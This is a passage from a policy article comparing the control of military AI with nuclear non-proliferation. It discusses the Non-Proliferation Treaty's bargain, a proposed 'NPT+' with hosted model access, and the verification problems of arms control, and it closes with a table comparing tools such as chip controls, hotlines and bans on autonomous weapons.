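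A promise to protect an ally is also a poorer substitute for military AI than for a nuclear weapon. An ally may never need to use a nuclear weapon, but it needs to find drones and guard its borders every day, so refusing to equip it could send it to another supplier. A partial solution is to let allies use hosted systems while the supplier keeps the weights. This limits copying, but the ally could lose access through an order like the one that shut off Anthropic's models in June 2026. The supplier could also insist on joint testing and training. One more country would then have military AI, but it would be less likely to have an accident.

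### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, is the most important attempt to deal with both an arms race and the spread of a weapon. Most of its members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections of their civilian facilities. In return, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology and receive help with it. The five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

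Each half of the bargain can support the other. States that give up a weapon want assurance that the states keeping it will show restraint, and the nuclear powers can limit their arsenals more easily if few other states threaten them. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that without the treaty, the United States and Russia might have wanted more warheads to counter more threats, which would have made their arms-reduction agreements harder to sustain.

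The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has limited the spread of nuclear weapons better than it has limited the arms race. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and four of them (India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea) are outside the treaty or have announced their withdrawal. South Africa dismantled its weapons before joining, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union. But the superpowers' arsenals kept growing until the mid-1980s, and the later cuts came through separate agreements. The last of these, New START, expired in February 2026 without a successor (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, 2026).

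The treaty's promise of civilian help also left a loophole. Peaceful nuclear technology can include enriching uranium and extracting plutonium, so a state can get close to a bomb while claiming to follow the rules. Miller names Iran as the most recent country to use this strategy.

The treaty relied on the superpowers, which protected states that complied and threatened some that didn't. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite scholars who think the United States gave non-proliferation as much priority as rebuilding Europe or maintaining the Cold War balance of power. A treaty on AI without that level of commitment would probably be much weaker.

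### What an AI version could offer

Emery-Xu and colleagues call their AI version of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty "NPT+". It would limit the most advanced AI to a few states, set rules for how those states use it, and compensate other states, possibly with hosted access to AI models. A country could then use the models in its hospitals and factories without holding the weights.

The first problem is deciding what the other states should give up. They will not give up all military AI, but they might agree not to train the most powerful models, or not to field certain autonomous weapons. A limit on training is easier to monitor, but it would do little about the guidance modules and small models that armies already use.

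Compensation is also difficult. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that restricting chips would be difficult or impossible if the chips that national economies depend on are also good enough for advanced AI. Hosted access avoids this problem, but after June 2026 many governments will doubt American promises of access. They would have more reason to accept hosted access if several suppliers guaranteed it or an international body ran the data centres. Some would also want protection against neighbours that refused to join.

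The hardest part would be getting the leading powers to promise restraint. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of major powers agreeing to restrict the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. They did ban biological weapons, but British analysts thought those weapons added little to the deterrence that hydrogen bombs already provided. Leading powers are therefore unlikely to promise to stop developing military AI. They could more plausibly promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, test their systems properly and follow rules for encounters between drones. These promises would make their rivalry less dangerous, but states asked to give up the technology might think they were getting too little in return.

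Nuclear-style controls on AI would work best if the danger levels off as the technology improves. Once the superpowers could each survive a first strike and retaliate, an extra warhead gave little advantage, so they could accept limits. Emery-Xu and colleagues say it is unknown whether AI will follow this pattern. If every improvement brings a new advantage, even a small club of states would keep taking risks to stay ahead of each other.

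### The main tools compared

Any such agreement would also need monitoring, which states often leave out. Wan and colleagues studied 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Tools that depend on visible behaviour are therefore easier to start with than those that require access to secret programmes. The side effects in the table are judgements based on the evidence above, and some would depend on how governments used the tool.

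| Tool | Problem it addresses | States needed | What must be observable | Side effect on the other problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotlines and rules for encounters | Rivalry | Two or more rivals | How ships, aircraft and drones behave | Little effect on spread |
| Limits on systems between leading powers | Rivalry | Two or three | Data centres, tests and deployments | May slow imitation, but worried allies may want their own systems |
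| Chip controls | Spread | A few suppliers | Where chips are and who uses them | May add to a rival's grievance and hasten its self-sufficiency |
| Shared test standards and incident reports | Accidents, whether from racing or spread | Any willing states | Whether armies follow the standards | May speed up adoption slightly |
| Shared data, software and engineers | Accidents among new adopters | A supplier and a recipient | How the recipient uses the help | Suppliers may compete for influence by offering more |
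| Arming allies | Rivalry, by deterring an attack | A supplier and its allies | Deliveries and resale | Adds new holders |
| Ban on autonomous weapons that target people | Both | As many as possible, including exporters | Use in battle, since software is hidden | States that join may fear neighbours that don't |
| Bargain like the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Both | Nearly all, with the leading powers committed | Chip shipments, large data centres and the leading powers' conduct | Civilian help may spread capability, and unequal rules may cause resentment |
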